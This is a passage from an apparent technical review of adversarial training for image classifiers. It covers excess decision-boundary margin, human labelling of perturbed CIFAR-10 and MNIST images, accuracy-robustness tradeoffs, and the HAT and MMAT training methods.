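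The first experiment used artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction separates two classes and the other 99 contain only noise. In a network with ten hidden layers, the median ℓ2 margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 within the space of all 99 noise directions, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise.

Even a linear classifier has large margins in most directions, because a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a linear classifier's typical margin along a random direction would be about 55 (√3,072) times its smallest margin. A large margin in one direction is therefore evidence of excess only if it is large compared with another network's margin in the same direction, or if the direction leads towards images of another class.

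For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues grouped directions by spatial frequency, from low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while on CIFAR-10 the margins were more even. Swapping high and low frequencies in the training images largely swapped the margins on MNIST and ImageNet, so the pattern depends on the data, not just the architecture.

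Adversarial training increased margins at all frequencies, but most at high ones. On ImageNet, the ordinarily trained network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency margins grew most even though the training perturbations had hardly any high-frequency content. Margin therefore increased in directions that the attacks barely used, which is close to what the excess-margin explanation predicts.

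In their experiments, DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network, reached 93.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, 89.67% when they removed the high frequencies from its training images, and 82.90% after adversarial training. Ignoring fine detail therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points, a third of the drop from adversarial training. The remaining drop of about 7 points must have another source, which could include excess margin at lower frequencies.

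Paiton and colleagues chose directions by how close they were to the boundary instead of by frequency. As they added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and it varied less between directions in the adversarially trained network. The increase in margin therefore extends beyond the single worst direction.

### From a histogram to an estimate of excess

A histogram of margins can show how much surplus a network has at a given ε. It plots the margin $m$ of each correctly classified test image, measured in the same norm as ε, and misclassified images are counted separately. The share of all test images with $m > \varepsilon$ estimates robust accuracy, and each of those images has a surplus of $m - \varepsilon$.

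Robust accuracies at several budgets give a coarse histogram without any new measurements. If a network withstands an attack on an image at 8/255 but not at 12/255, the estimated margin lies between the two. Xu and colleagues tested WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at five budgets. Subtracting neighbouring accuracies gives these shares of the test images:

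| Estimated ℓ∞ margin | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | DyART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (misclassified) | 14.35% | 17.08% | 14.45% |
| Up to 8/255 | 32.45% | 28.64% | 30.86% |
| 8/255 to 12/255 | 20.26% | 17.63% | 18.95% |
| 12/255 to 16/255 | 16.82% | 15.06% | 14.95% |
| Above 16/255 | 16.12% | 21.59% | 20.79% |

After standard adversarial training, 53.20% of the images have margins above 8/255, and 30% of those have margins above 16/255. For TRADES, 40% of the images with margins above 8/255 also exceed 16/255. The average surplus is the area under the robust accuracy curve to the right of ε. Joining the known points with straight lines and stopping at 16/255 gives about 5.1/255 per robust image for standard adversarial training and 5.5/255 for TRADES. The cutoff makes these figures too low, while any adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed make them too high.

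TRADES has more surplus than standard adversarial training and lower clean accuracy, as the excess-margin explanation predicts. But DyART has nearly as much surplus as TRADES, and its clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy therefore isn't determined by surplus in the nearest direction alone. It depends on whether the extra region contains images of other classes, which a histogram can't show.

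This calculation also leaves out surplus in other directions. An image with a margin of 6/255 contributes nothing to the total, even if the boundary is 60/255 away in another adversarial direction. Testing Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's claim therefore also requires a histogram of directional margins. Liang and colleagues also use margin histograms to judge MMAT.

### Common errors

Comparing a margin with ε can be meaningless if the two are measured in different norms. For example, an ℓ2 margin of 0.5 can't show whether a CIFAR-10 image has excess margin at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DeepFool's original results need particular care because they are distances divided by the norm of the image.

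Sometimes the search finds no adversarial example. Leaving those images out removes what may be the largest margins and makes the surplus look too small. Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to the image and reran DeepFool until it succeeded. This gives every image a value, but for some images it may be a very loose upper bound. It is safer to record the margin as "above the largest distance searched" and report medians or shares instead of averages. The results also depend on the limits of the search. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid colour values, which in some subspaces left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't impose that limit.

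Misclassified images can also distort an average. Mickisch and colleagues found that, after both kinds of training, these images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Their averages, like Wu and Yu's, count a misclassified image's distance to the boundary as ordinary margin. But that distance is how far the image must move to leave the wrong class, so it provides no robustness.

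Margins on training images can also be a poor guide to margins on test images. Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between them in ordinary training, but adversarial training can change the boundary very locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, then continued training after replacing 100 of its training images with adversarial versions that kept their original labels. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the attacked directions but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. Adversarially trained networks are also often more robust on their training images than on new ones, so a histogram of training margins can show a surplus that test images don't have.

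## How much margin robustness requires

Calling a margin excessive requires a standard for how large it should be. The simplest standard is the test budget ε, applied to every image. Another standard is half the distance to the nearest image of a different class. If every image had a perturbation ball of that radius, no two balls from different classes would overlap. A third is the distance at which the true label changes, where the true label is whatever people would call the picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this distance as

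$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \Delta \rVert : O(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $O$ is a labelling oracle (in practice, a group of people), $y$ is the original label, and $\bot$ is the oracle's answer for pictures with no recognisable class.

These standards can conflict for a single image. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 40/255 away, the smallest change that makes a person see another class is 14/255, and the network's margin in the direction of that change is 17/255.

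| Standard | Distance | Verdict on a margin of 17/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Test budget | 8/255 | 9/255 too much |
| Half the distance to another class | 20/255 | 3/255 too little |
| Change of true label | 14/255 | 3/255 too much |

The test budget ε sets the minimum margin, and ε*(x), the distance at which the correct label changes, sets the maximum. If ε is 8/255 and ε*(x) is 14/255, extra margin does no harm up to 14/255 because the network's answer is still right, but beyond that the answer is wrong. If ε*(x) is smaller than ε, no boundary can meet both limits, and a network that withstands every attack at ε has too much margin even if its margin doesn't exceed ε. Half the distance to another class is only a guess at ε*(x), but a computer can measure it without human judgment.

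### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. They used an exact search on four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
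|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 (54/255) | 0.220 (56/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 (24/255) | 0.110 (28/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A few images are exceptions. SVHN's 73,257 training examples include two copies of one image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, and the figure of 0.094 excludes all three. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

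Perturbation balls stop overlapping when images are 16/255 apart, and the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are more than three times that far apart. The dataset therefore has no pair like the invented one at 12/255. Even after an attack, a CIFAR-10 training image stays at least 46/255 away from every training image of another class. This weakens the crossover argument that a uniform budget is too large.

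Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Their classifier picks the class nearest to the input. Suppose all classes are at least 2r apart. An image is then at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

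Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, while the proof concerns every image that could occur. They argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none appear between the test and training sets.

Even if such a classifier exists, training may not find it. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.51% on the test images. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was about 93% in training and 44% in testing. The network had therefore fitted almost all the training images and most of their perturbation balls, but this fit did not carry over to new images. Excess margin could contribute to this gap, because test images lie in the space between training images.

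Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. As a partial remedy, they tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With standard adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy to 85.20% but lowered robust accuracy from 43.51% to 43.07%.

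### The maximum usable budget

Half the distance between the closest images of different classes may be too large a training budget. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) also considered mixtures of images. For each training image, they took the nearest images of another class, as many as an image has values (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and found the weighted average of them that was closest to the original image. The smallest distance in the dataset between an image and its closest average is R*, which they propose as the largest budget that training can safely use.

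| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes (ℓ2) | R* (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

R* is below half the distance for SVHN and CIFAR-10 but above it for the two simpler datasets. The SVHN figures are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 1.003 and 0.525.

Beyond R*, the boundary has to bend around the averaged picture if it still shows the original class. If the picture shows another class or nothing recognisable, training on it with the original label adds label noise. On CIFAR-10, Kienitz and colleagues found that most of these pictures were strongly blurred versions of the original with no clear object, so they concluded that larger budgets introduce noise.

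The most extreme image determines R*, so R* is a poor guide to the typical image. Of the 450,000 combinations of a CIFAR-10 image and another class, only 132 give an averaged picture within 1.375 of the original image. Adding these pictures to the training set had no measurable effect. To get an effect, the researchers instead set the threshold for each image at half its nearest-neighbour distance, which gave 26,608 pictures. Adding these with the original image's label lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adding them with the neighbours' label raised it. On SVHN, test accuracy fell with either label.

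Kienitz and colleagues also tested published robust networks on the 132 pictures. Four of these networks gave each picture the same label as its original image in 79% to 94% of cases. After ordinary training, the same architectures did so in 50% to 62% of cases. Kienitz and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a more complex boundary, but a larger margin in those directions would produce the same result.

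R* is harder to apply to the usual ℓ∞ budget. Changing 340 of a CIFAR-10 image's values by 8/255 is enough to move it more than 0.578 in the ℓ2 norm. But this doesn't prove that the ℓ∞ ball contains the averaged picture, because some of that picture's values may differ from the original's by more than 8/255. For ℓ2 attacks, R* can be compared directly with the budget. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is below R* for CIFAR-10 but above it for SVHN.

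### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

Researchers have to show altered pictures to people to find out where the true label changes. In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, the reverse of an ordinary one, the alteration changes the class people see but not the network's answer.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change. They built a network that can run backwards and that outputs the logits along with many values not used for classification. Combining one image's logits with another image's unused values and running the network backwards produced an image that looked like the second but had exactly the first's logits. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet. These examples show that a network can ignore important content, but because the networks had ordinary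 training, they don't show whether adversarial training makes the problem worse.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examines the same question inside the perturbation ball, as does a larger, later study by Tramèr and colleagues. Both used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks were already robust to large perturbations. The attack takes a test digit and finds the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then moves every pixel of the test digit towards that image by at most ε. A second version instead limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm), and its successful examples changed 25.9 pixels on average. Neither version uses the network under test.

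Tramèr and colleagues made 100 examples for each setting. One author also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit.

| Attack | Examples with a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
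| ℓ∞, budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |

The automatic figures may be slightly high. The earlier paper's table also gives 21% and 55%, but its text reports agreement on a new label for only 14 and 48 of the 100 examples.

The researchers then checked how often networks gave the new label on the successful examples. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of them and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none, a difference of about seven images. In the earlier paper, the undefended network also scored 0% at this budget, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

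The case is clearer for a certified defence that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Their network has a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 alters its correct answer. On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. The guarantee is valid, but it covers altered images that people read as a different digit, so part of the certified margin is excess.

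Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended one did. The network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended one on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above. Its margin was thus too small in the most vulnerable direction and apparently too large in directions that turn one digit into another.

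Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found a similar effect with another MNIST network. Adversarial training at 0.3 lowered the network's agreement with people on the hand-made examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both kinds of adversarial example, with labels from ten people for the invariance-based ones, raised agreement to 71.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 88.9% to 79.0%.

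These results also show that distances between images are a weak standard, because the true boundary can be much closer than the midpoint between the nearest images with different labels. In MNIST, the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.812 apart, so the midpoint is 0.406 from each. Yet people changed their answer for 88% of the hand-made examples at 0.4 and 26% at 0.3.

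### Overly robust features

It may seem odd that a network can ignore changes of class and still score well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with *overly robust features*, which predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but don't determine what people see. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that the true label changes at distance ε*, and that someone trains a network at a larger budget ε. The network can fit the training data only if no two training images with different labels lie within ε of each other. The dataset must therefore leave out many pictures that people could label.
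2. MNIST probably does leave them out. Its digits are centred and straightened, and even an unlimited supply of such digits might not include the altered ones.
3. To do well on test images too, the network needs a feature that predicts the label and that a perturbation of size ε can't reverse. Cleaning a dataset can create such a feature by removing unusual images. The number of bright pixels, for example, should say little about whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well and withstands perturbations of 0.4.
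4. Training at the larger budget favours this feature over the one that people use, because an attacker can reverse the latter within the budget.

They illustrate the argument with an artificial problem. The true label is the sign of $x_1$, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. Another feature, $x_2$, is 1 or −1 and hardly predicts the label outside the dataset, but after the data is cleaned it matches the label in, say, 99% of examples. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ has 99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, which is excellent by the usual test. But its margin along $x_1$ is infinite, so a change of just over 0.5 to $x_1$ can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

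If this explanation is right, training on varied images should help, because it makes the accidental features less useful. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the attack during training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### People's labels for attacked CIFAR-10 images

MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so these results don't show that labels change at the smaller budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and others in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested 8/255 directly. Its best network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it misclassified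 2,629 test images under attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, the labellers correctly identified about 64% of the attacked images, 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others mostly showed no clear object.

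An image that crosses the network's boundary has therefore usually not crossed the true one. All 2,629 images were on the wrong side of the network's boundary, but 72% still showed the original class well enough to count as valid, and only about 11% looked like the class the network chose. The share that look like the chosen class is probably even lower for less robust networks, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and others that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. So when an attack moves a training image across a partly trained network's boundary, the original label is normally still right, and moving the boundary outwards is the correct response.

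The budget of 8/255 is too large for a small share of images. The roughly 280 deceptive images make up nearly 3% of the test set, and a network that kept their original labels would gain robust accuracy by disagreeing with people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. Raising robust accuracy much above 90% at this budget may therefore require excess margin. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

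These estimates are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted one network instead of searching for the smallest change that would alter a person's answer. The network also misclassified 632 of the images without any attack, and some of these may have been hard to recognise from the start.

Surveys of whether people notice a perturbation don't measure whether they can still recognise the object. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people saw bird photographs with perturbations from 1/255 to 8/255 and were asked whether each photograph had been altered, but a viewer may notice the change and still recognise the bird.

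### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict in principle

Tighter boundaries can recover clean accuracy only if robustness doesn't require losing it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which it does. The label is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time.

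An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that together they look like those of the opposite class. The strong feature is too large to reverse. Now take any classifier with 99% clean accuracy:

1. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. The classifier makes errors on at most 1% of all inputs, so it gets at least four fifths of this 5% right by following the weak features.
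2. When the strong feature is right and the attacker shifts the weak ones, the input looks exactly like an unattacked input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier therefore chooses the other class at least four fifths of the time, and its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, robust accuracy is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 95% robust accuracy can have at most 95% clean accuracy on this problem, wherever its boundary lies. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the data distribution.

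Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply that photographs differ from the artificial problem. Its two classes overlap, and the proof needs a budget at least as large as the distance between their averages in each weak feature. In the four datasets they measured, the budget is at most a third of the smallest distance between classes. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, and that robust training stops networks from using those features.

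Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, offer a third explanation, that a robust classifier exists but learning it takes far too much data. In their artificial problem, an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of many large features, and one tiny feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier reads the tiny feature and is always right. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and it can only guess on combinations it hasn't seen. With 50,000 training examples, 23 features are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

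Prach and Lampert found signs of the same problem in real images. On CIFAR-10, they kept only directions that hold a tiny part of the variation between images, too little for a robust classifier to use, and networks still classified the images accurately. More training data also reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This fits the large gap between training and test accuracy that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured. If that gap accounts for most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, removing excess margin can recover only the rest.

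### Definitions of robustness

Another reply to the claim of an inherent conflict is to question the usual definition of robustness. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off may come from requiring the network's output to stay constant around each image. They propose *local equivariance* instead, meaning that the output should change where the true label does.

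*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) compares several definitions of an attacker's success. These definitions differ when the true label changes inside the ε-ball, as when ε is 8/255 and the label changes at 6/255 in one direction.

| What the network must do | Margin needed in that direction |
|---|---|
| Give the same answer throughout the ball | More than 8/255 |
| Give the true label at every point in the ball | Exactly 6/255 |
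| Be correct wherever the true label is still the original one | At least 6/255 |

Only the second definition penalises a margin that is too large. The first requires an excess of at least 2/255, and the third permits any amount. Standard adversarial training resembles the first, because it keeps the original label on every attacked image.

If no perturbation within the budget changes a true label, all three definitions agree. That seems to hold for most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, so changing the definition would directly affect only a minority of them. The choice of definition matters more at larger budgets. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes adapting the required robustness to the margins in the data, which would replace the single budget.

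Definitions based on the true label are hard to use because they require the oracle's label at every point. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification problem. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image by comparing it with one example of each class. People therefore have to determine ε*(x) one image at a time, and a method that trains on 50,000 images needs an estimate that takes less work.

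## Two methods built to remove excess margin

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) and moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT) use neural networks instead of people to estimate where the boundary should be. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli developed HAT from their finding about excess margin. It treats an ordinarily trained network's prediction as a sign that another class should begin nearby. Liang and colleagues argued against a uniform budget, so their method, MMAT, estimates how far each training image lies from the boundary and adjusts the strength of the attack to match.

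### The HAT loss

HAT keeps both terms of TRADES and adds a third. In the form that Yang and colleagues give, with small changes of notation, the loss for one image is

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big) + \gamma \, L\big(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial example that PGD finds inside the perturbation ball. The *helper example* $\tilde{x}$ and its label $\tilde{y}$ are

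$$\tilde{x} = x + 2(x' - x), \qquad \tilde{y} = \arg\max_k f_{\text{std}}(x')_k$$

where $f_{\text{std}}$ is an ordinarily trained network whose parameters stay fixed.

The weight of the TRADES penalty is β here. The third term is cross-entropy on the helper example, and γ sets its weight.

The helper example is the clean image plus twice the adversarial perturbation. If PGD raises a colour value from 120 to 128, the helper's value is 136. The helper is usually outside the perturbation ball, where neither standard adversarial training nor TRADES places any examples. Its label is the ordinary network's prediction for the adversarial example, not for the helper itself.

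Suppose that $x$ is a photograph of a cat and the ordinary network predicts "dog" at $x'$. The first two terms then train the new network to predict "cat" at the photograph and at a distance of 8/255, and the third trains it to predict "dog" at 16/255. The network can satisfy all three only if its boundary crosses the line between 8/255 and 16/255. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, describe the effect as encouraging the output to stay constant under attacks of size ε, but less so beyond that. They also found that adding a helper term appreciably improved a method that detects images unlike the training data.

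A person would usually consider the label "dog" wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 images still show their original class after an attack at 8/255, and many probably still do at 16/255. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli themselves describe helper examples as "wrongly labelled". HAT therefore defines excess margin by the test budget, not by the point where the true label changes. As a result, a network that fits its helper examples perfectly will fail on perturbations of twice the training budget, even if the picture still shows a cat. When the size of the attacks is uncertain, it makes sense to test a HAT network at larger budgets too.

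Some helper examples keep the original label, because PGD attacks the network being trained and the ordinary network may still predict "cat" at the resulting image. The third term then trains the network to predict "cat" as far out as 16/255, which pushes the boundary away. Whether the helpers reduce margin overall therefore depends on how often these attacks also fool the ordinary network.

Each helper also limits the margin in only one direction, the one that PGD chose for that image in that update. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased margins most at high spatial frequencies, although the attacks had hardly any high-frequency content. HAT makes a helper example by doubling the PGD perturbation, which adds hardly any high-frequency content either. HAT can therefore limit margins directly in the directions that PGD attacks, but it could reduce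 margin growth at high frequencies only as a side effect.

### One image through a HAT update

A two-class example with invented numbers shows how the three terms act on one photograph of a cat. At the start, the "cat" logit is higher than the "dog" logit even at the helper example, so the boundary is more than 16/255 away in this direction. If the gap between the logits keeps shrinking at the same rate, it reaches zero at about 18.5/255.

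The derivative of the loss with respect to each lead shows whether the update will raise or lower that lead. The weights are β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5.

1. At the clean image, the first term raises the lead by 0.100 and the second lowers it by 0.304, because lower confidence there would bring the two outputs closer together.
2. At the adversarial example, the second term raises the lead by 2.5 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.500.
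3. At the helper example, which has the label "dog", the third term lowers the lead by 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275.

A real update changes parameters that all three points share, so the effects mix. If each lead simply moved by the amount above, the result would be:

| Point | Distance | Probability of "cat" before | Lead before | Change | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0.90 | 2.197 | −0.204 | 1.993 |
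| Adversarial example | 8/255 | 0.70 | 0.847 | +0.500 | 1.347 |
| Helper example | 16/255 | 0.55 | 0.201 | −0.275 | −0.074 |

The helper example is now on the "dog" side, and the boundary has moved in from about 18.5/255 to 15.6/255. The network has also become more confident about the adversarial example. Without the third term, nothing would have lowered the lead at 16/255, and it would probably have risen, since a network that becomes more confident at 8/255 tends to become more confident just beyond it.

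The third term's effect on the boundary weakens as the boundary moves inward. It falls to 0.05 when the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.10 at the helper example. HAT therefore has no precise target for the margin. It allows the boundary to lie anywhere between ε and 2ε in this direction, so the excess can be as large as 8/255 at the usual budget.

### Results and settings for HAT

The code repository for *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) gives these results for training without extra data. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

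| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 79.30% | 33.47% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 93.08% | 52.83% |
| TinyImageNet | 8/255 | 52.60% | 18.14% |

The first three rows are for ResNet-18 and the last is for a close variant. The repository also lists much higher figures for larger networks trained on additional images, such as 91.30% clean accuracy and 62.50% robust accuracy for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Those runs combine HAT with improvements from other papers, so they don't show how much the helper examples contribute.

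The first stage of training trains an ordinary ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, and the second runs HAT for another 50 epochs with β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5. For WRN-28-10 with additional data, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli raise β to 3.5. HAT adds little computation, because each update needs one more prediction from the ordinary network and one more training pass on the helper examples, while the PGD attack already needs about ten passes.

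HAT's low value of β makes its benefit hard to judge. *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, 2024) retrained HAT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and averaged three runs. HAT, with β = 2.5, had 1.36 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.58 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. But the TRADES runs used a weight of 5. In the original TRADES experiments, lowering the weight from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 2.10 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.97 points. In both comparisons, clean accuracy rises by a little over two points for each point of robust accuracy lost, so the lower weight alone could explain the difference between HAT and TRADES. A run with β = 2.5 and γ = 0 is needed to isolate the effect of the helper examples.

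Results for a larger network are more favourable to HAT, though not on every dataset. With WRN-34-10, Yang and colleagues found that HAT beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 1.12 points in clean accuracy and 0.32 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, HAT's clean accuracy was 1.81 points lower than that of TRADES.

If the helper examples do produce a gain, a smaller margin may not be the cause. The label $\tilde{y}$ is the class an ordinarily trained network would choose, so it also gives the network being trained information about which classes resemble each other. Al-Najjar and colleagues therefore classify HAT as a *distillation* method, in which the outputs of a second network, the teacher, guide training. To separate the two explanations, one could compare the directional margins of a network trained with helpers and a network trained with the same teacher but no helpers.

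### Boundary adversarial examples

A 2022 variant of the helper idea addresses *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in adversarial training while it keeps rising on the training images. Early stopping, averaging predictions over epochs and small perturbations of the network's weights all reduce robust overfitting, but they can also lower clean accuracy below that of standard adversarial training.

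The variant adds *boundary adversarial examples*, which are attacked images saved as they cross the decision boundary. PGD already produces a sequence of increasingly successful images, so saving one adds very little computation. For example, if an image crosses at the fourth of ten steps, the method can keep the fourth image and let the attack continue. A crossing image is at most ε from the original, whereas a HAT helper is up to 2ε away, so the crossing image shows where the boundary is now but doesn't test the space beyond the ball. The method has no crossing image to save when PGD can't push an image across the boundary, and such images are the most likely to have excess margin.

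### How MMAT sorts images and sets budgets

MMAT gives each training image one of four budgets. Liang and colleagues derived the budgets from a *strategy network*, an ordinary product of standard adversarial training at 8/255, as follows:

1. Set the budget to zero for every image that the network misclassifies.
2. Estimate the ℓ∞ margin of each correctly classified image with DeepFool, and rank the images by margin.
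3. Put the nearest 40% in a near group, whose budget is the largest margin in the group.
4. Put the next 30% in a middle group, whose budget is the group's average margin.
5. Put the last 30% in a far group, whose budget is the smallest margin in the group.

For CIFAR-10, the rules give budgets of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. No image in the near group has a margin above 5/255, so an attack at 5/255 can still move all of them to the boundary or past it. MMAT reduces how far these images cross the boundary but not how many cross it. The far group is the only one in which every attacked image stays on its own side, because its budget equals the smallest margin in the group.

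The estimates behind the budgets may also be too large. The DeepFool formula that Liang and colleagues print uses probabilities, whereas the method works better with logits. For a linear network with two classes and a lead of φ, a logit step lands exactly on the boundary, but a probability step is too long by a factor of

$$\frac{\sinh \varphi}{\varphi}$$

This factor is 1.18 when the lead is 1 and 6.8 when it is 4. DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so it doesn't correct the overshoot. If the code follows the printed formula, it may greatly overestimate the margins of images that the network classifies with confidence. The ranking of images by margin might still be right, but the budget for the far group would be too high.

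Running DeepFool on every image in every epoch would add a lot of computation to an already slow method. Liang and colleagues therefore replace the margin with the largest logit, which the network computes anyway. In the strategy network, groups with larger margins also had larger top logits. A correctly classified image belongs to the near group if its largest logit is at most 2, the middle group if it is between 2 and 6, and the far group if it is above 6.

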